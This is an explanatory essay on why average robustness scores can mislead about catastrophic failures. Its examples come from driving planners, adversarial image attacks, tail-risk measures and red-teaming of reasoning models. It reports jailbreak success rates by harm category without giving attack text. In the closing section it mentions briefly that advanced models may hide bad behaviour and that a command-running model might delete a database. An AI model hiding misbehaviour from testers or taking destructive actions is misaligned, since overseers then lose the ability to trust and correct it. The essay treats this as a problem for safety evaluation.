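Average robustness scores can mislead about catastrophic failures if the test is too short to include the worst ones, if the score counts a trivial error the same as a disastrous one, or if the test conditions differ from those in which the system is used.

Running more trials helps only when the test was too short. Random testing could not rank 36 of Uesato and colleagues' 50 humanoid agents because those 36 never failed during it, and Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the testers drew more than about 1,000 answers per request. Longer or better-targeted tests fix both problems. But in the example of 10,000 decisions, using the error rate led to the wrong repair because it counted every error equally, and more trials would only have made that rate more precise. Trials on dry roads also can't measure a car's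 failure rate on ice, however many are run.

### When an average is enough

An average robustness score ranks systems correctly when the systems that fail less often in routine cases also fail less often in critical ones.

| System | Failure rate, routine cases | Failure rate, critical cases | Average failure rate | Critical failures per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 2.02% | 400 |
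| B | 1% | 2% | 1.01% | 200 |
| C | 0.5% | 6% | 0.56% | 600 |

Someone who chooses between A and B by their averages will pick B, which also has half as many critical failures as A. But C has the best average and the most critical failures. Further training on routine cases could turn A into C if it slightly damaged A's handling of critical cases.

When the rates do move together, comparing averages takes far fewer test cases than comparing critical failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B is better than A at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 random cases per system when comparing averages and about 118,000 when comparing only critical failures.

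If the tester can identify critical cases in advance, though, they need only about 1,100 of them per system. Fewer than 400 would be enough to show that C is worse than B, so checking whether the average can be trusted often takes little testing.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a system is safe enough to release. B is the best of the three, but it fails twice as often in critical cases as it does on average.

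### Perfect scores for dangerous plans

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two common scores for self-driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path for the next few seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned path and the path an expert driver took. The rater feedback score compares the plan with a few reference paths that people have rated, with a maximum score of 10.

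The researchers used 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Annotators judged whether each plan had a danger that the expert's path did not. AI models then sorted the dangers into 32 types, and people reviewed the results.

| Planner | Average displacement error | Plans that added any danger | Plans that added a collision danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
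| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert on average but added dangers most often. Displacement from the expert can miss these dangers because it counts a metre towards a cyclist the same as a metre away from one.

The rater feedback score did no better. It gave a perfect 10 to a plan that failed to give way to a cyclist, a plan that crept into an intersection while the expert stayed put, and a plan that headed for the edge of the road on a turn. In the first two scenes, the top-rated reference path made the same mistake as the planner. In the third, the formula relied too heavily on distance and failed on a sharp curve. Sun and colleagues chose these three plans as illustrations, but they also found that 40% of the plans in the highest-scoring of ten groups added a danger. If the groups were about equal in size, that is only about six of 15 plans for each planner.

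This is fairly good evidence that both scores can rank planners wrongly, but weak evidence about crashes, because the annotators counted plausible future risks and nobody drove the plans. The annotators who agreed well with each other were the researchers, who also built VMA and had to write their own version of Poutine.

The new measure also weights errors equally, so poor driving quality counts as much as a likely collision. About half of Poutine's added dangers were cases of poor driving quality. RAP is still ahead on collision dangers alone, but it leads Poutine by only about a dozen scenes.

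Sun and colleagues also argue that their measure identifies scenes that are hard for every planner, because Poutine added a danger in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. But Poutine added a danger in 65% of all scenes, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 65%. When scenes are ranked by displacement, the worst tenth for each planner overlap by 56%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Displacement may therefore identify hard scenes well, even though it's a poor guide to which planner is safer.

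### A score from one kind of attack

An image classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. It depends on the *norm* used to measure how much the attacker has changed an image. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ1 norm measures the sum of all the changes, so an attacker with a limited ℓ1 budget can still alter a few pixels a lot.

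Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten classifiers from a public leaderboard that uses only ℓ∞. Their leaderboard scores average 63.6%. When Talluri attacked them under several norms, robust accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average across the norms and by 23.5 points under the worst one. If the drops start from the leaderboard scores, that leaves about 51% on average and 40% at worst. (The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points.)

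This is weak evidence about the size of the problem because it comes from one independent researcher and one dataset of small images, CIFAR-10. The gap also depends on how large a change the tester allows under each norm. Talluri tried ℓ1 limits from 1 to 10, and there is no natural way to decide which of these matches a given ℓ∞ limit.

The single-norm score overstates the classifiers' robust accuracy by about 23.5 points on average, which matters to anyone who requires, say, 50% robust accuracy before release. That drop doesn't show that the leaderboard ranks the classifiers wrongly, because their order would stay the same if each one lost about 23.5 points.

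Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average had improved. Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the strongest attack the testers include.

### Measuring the tail

A tester can calculate the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes, instead of averaging over all outcomes. *SHARP* (2026) compares the safety of language models mainly by their CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. A percentile is simpler, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

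Suppose system P loses 10 in one run in ten, system Q loses 1,000 in one run in 1,000, and neither loses anything the rest of the time.

| Measure | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

The averages are equal, and the 95th percentile makes Q look harmless. The 5% CVaR correctly ranks Q as more dangerous, but only by a factor of two, because it averages each loss of 1,000 with 49 runs that lose nothing.

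If two systems fail less often than α and lose nothing otherwise, each one's CVaR at level α is its average loss divided by α, so CVaR ranks them exactly as the average does. A tester comparing two such systems, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, therefore gains nothing by using a 5% CVaR instead of the average.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting tail measures for systems that fail in the tail. It defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at least as bad as the chosen percentile, which works when losses vary smoothly but not for Q. Q's 95th percentile loss is zero and every run is at least that bad, so the formula averages every run and gives 1 instead of 20. Averaging only the worst 5% of runs avoids this problem.

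A smaller α focuses the measure more on the worst outcomes but leaves fewer results to average. A test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of including none of Q's losses, in which case the estimated 5% CVaR is zero. In the other 10% of tests, the estimate is at least 200, ten times the true value. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a method for choosing between driving plans, averages only the worst few outcomes it predicts for each plan. With 20 predictions and an α of 10%, for example, that would be two outcomes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), on training models from human preferences, averages the worst quarter of 100 samples. This makes the estimate less noisy, but the worst quarter can include much fairly ordinary performance.

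A *worst-k average* is the mean score on the k worst groups of test cases, such as the three worst categories in a benchmark. It is easy to calculate, but a group can rank among the worst because of bad luck as well as real weakness. If a model's true failure rate is 20% in each of ten categories with 35 prompts each, the worst category will show a failure rate of a little over 30% on average. A tester can avoid this bias by using half the prompts to choose the worst categories and the other half to measure them, though each step then has fewer prompts.

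To calculate a *severity-weighted failure rate*, the tester gives each failure a severity score, adds up the scores and divides by the number of trials. If the scores are in units of harm, the result estimates the expected loss per case. The scores are often guesses, like the impact scores in red-teaming, and a single severe failure can determine the result. Suppose a failure with a severity of 100,000 happens once in 10,000 cases on average, so its true contribution to the rate is 10. A test of 1,000 cases will estimate that contribution as zero about 90% of the time and as 100 or more the rest of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats severity as a separate dimension, alongside consistency and robustness. This at least keeps guesses about severity from changing the other figures.

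Another option is to forecast the worst case from a smaller test, as Jones and colleagues did for language models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training an agent so that such forecasts are accurate. It notes that safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, so a forecast may still be too low. When failure rates fall together, the average is therefore a good way to rank systems, but the worst case is no easier to predict.

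### The worst categories in a benchmark

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with the models they were built from. The benchmark's ten safety categories use attacks meant to get harmful answers. To check whether the average hid weak spots, Chen and colleagues also calculated worst-k averages, which include only the k categories with the worst scores.

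| Summary of the safety categories | How much worse the reasoning models scored |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 2.9 points |
| Worst five | 6.5 points |
| Worst three | 8.2 points |
| Worst one | 11.3 points |

The reasoning models did worse under every summary, so the average alone was enough to show which models were worse. But the gap in the worst category was about four times the gap in the average.

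The exact figures may not be reliable. Averaging the 12 pairs of models in the main results gives a safety gap of 4.9 points, not 2.9. Half of the categories have only 34 to 37 prompts, which makes the worst category's score especially noisy. The bias towards categories that scored badly by chance affects both models in a pair, so it should partly cancel in the difference between them, but the noise doesn't.

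The direction of the difference varied between pairs. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time against DPSK-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, and 58% of the time against LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model it came from, so the reasoning model was slightly safer on average. On copyright violations, however, attacks succeeded on 33 of 35 prompts (94%) against the reasoning model, compared with 21 (60%) against the original. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, even though it is one of the largest of many differences.

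The category with the highest failure rate isn't necessarily the most harmful one. Attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 97% of the time in the copyright category, but only 19% to 35% of the time in economic crime, violence, self-harm and sexual crime. Attacks on MiMo-7B-RL-Zero succeeded 97% of the time in self-harm. Judged only by the worst of these five categories, the two models appear equally unsafe. Across all ten categories, attacks succeeded 38% of the time against o1 and 74% of the time against MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and the average is the better guide in this case.

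Chen and colleagues sensibly addressed this by asking experts to choose three especially important categories before seeing any results. They found a gap of 6.1 points in those categories. The choice depends on judgement, but noise in the results can't influence it.

### When the worst case misleads

A successful worst-case attack shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. Of the two self-driving cars compared earlier, one was harder for an attacker to crash but crashed 1,000 times as often when not attacked. That car would get the better worst-case score, so a buyer also needs to know how often each car crashes without an attack.

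Worst-case scores also depend on how hard testers search. A red team that makes ten times as many attempts on the same system will usually find a worse failure. Two systems' worst cases are comparable only if testers searched both systems with equal effort and skill.

Developers who focus on the worst cases they have found may also fail to protect against others. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* using *heuristics*, the quick rules computer systems use for tasks such as assigning jobs to machines. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote new rules to replace existing ones.

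A computer can find the best possible solution to a small problem. The researchers could therefore search for the small case in which a rule fell furthest short of the best solution, and have the model improve the rule using that case. For comparison, the model wrote other rules using feedback on the worst 5% of a sample of workloads. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on larger problems.

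In one packing task, the rules based on the worst small cases did worse than the existing rule on 11% of workloads, while the rules based on the worst 5% did so on 0.08%. The rules based on the worst small cases also did much worse in the tail of a matching task, but the two approaches performed about equally in a traffic-routing task.

Karimi and colleagues used the same model and search method for both approaches and ran each five times, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But the approaches differ both in the size of the problems and in whether the model learned from one extreme case or from many bad ones, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It also measured the efficiency of computer systems, not safety.

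The same study shows why developers can't just go back to relying on the average. In one task, requests for limited space on a graphics processor arrive one at a time, and the existing rule accepts them in that order.

| What the model tried to improve | Average improvement | Streams of requests that did worse | Average change in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the old rule | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
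| The same average, with a search for harder training cases | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

The rules with the best averages rejected low-value requests to save space for higher-value ones. This worked on long streams, but on short ones the higher-value requests never came and the space went unused. Searching for harder training cases didn't help, because the model could still offset those losses with gains on other cases.

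Protecting the worst 5% in this task meant giving up more than half of the average improvement. In two other tasks, packing virtual machines and choosing server locations, the rules that protected the tail also had better averages than those designed for the average. Nobody could have told from the averages alone which of the three tasks had a conflict between average and tail performance.

Karimi and colleagues also compared the old and new rules on the same workloads, because otherwise the worst 5% of results may just come from the hardest workloads, on which any rule would do badly. If the worst 5% of the differences between the rules are improvements on average, the new rule must also be better on average across all workloads.

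To confirm such an improvement with 99% confidence, they used about 28,000 workloads per task. That is enough to estimate the size of a 5% tail to within about one percentage point. Estimating a one-in-1,000 tail with the same method and relative precision would take about 70 million workloads. Even sharper methods would take about 1.4 million, 50 times as many as for the 5% tail. The result also holds only for the kind of workload tested.

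### Must safety evidence bound the tail?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research needs a different standard of evidence from the rest of AI. Most AI research shows what a system can do and reports how well it does on average. Alignment research has to show that a system won't do certain things, some of them irreversible. If a few outcomes could do far more harm than all the others together, average performance is a poor measure of safety. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but a safety claim depends on what happens in the other 0.1% of cases.

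Advanced models are also harder to test because they may hide bad behaviour. Navaie concludes that alignment evidence must show that both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes are limited, and should be stronger the more severe and irreversible those outcomes are.

The core of this argument is sound, since systems B and C show that one system can have a better average than another but more critical failures. Providing the limit is difficult. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the accident records and well-defined failure modes needed to calculate such a number. He also accepts that no finite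 set of tests can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose system.

So the limit would have to come partly from other safeguards. In Navaie's example, nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection. For a language model that runs commands, one such layer is a backup that the model can't reach. With that backup, deleting a database does far less damage, whether or not anyone can measure how often the model would delete one.

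Navaie also checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for worst-case or adversarial results. Four papers reported them, all about red-teaming or robustness, and the six on other topics did not. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share reporting such results runs from 17% to 69%, so the pilot is only weak evidence about the field.

One can reply that much of the harm AI systems do is ordinary, and averages measure ordinary harm well. If a chatbot gives a billion answers and 1% of them each waste five minutes, people lose about 95 years in total. No single case is serious, so a worst-case measure would miss nearly all of this harm. Averages also work well for comparing systems when there are enough data. Waymo's cars have a lower average rate of injury crashes than human drivers, and this difference is among the strongest safety evidence for any AI system.

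Navaie partly agrees, since his proposal sets much lower requirements for exploratory research than for claims a company uses to justify releasing a system. For an ordinary harm, or a choice between two versions, a large enough average from realistic conditions is usually sufficient. For a claim that a system won't cause an irreversible disaster, an average is useful only if separate evidence shows that the failure rate in critical cases changes with the average. Without that evidence, the tester can still use the rule of three to report an upper limit on that rate.
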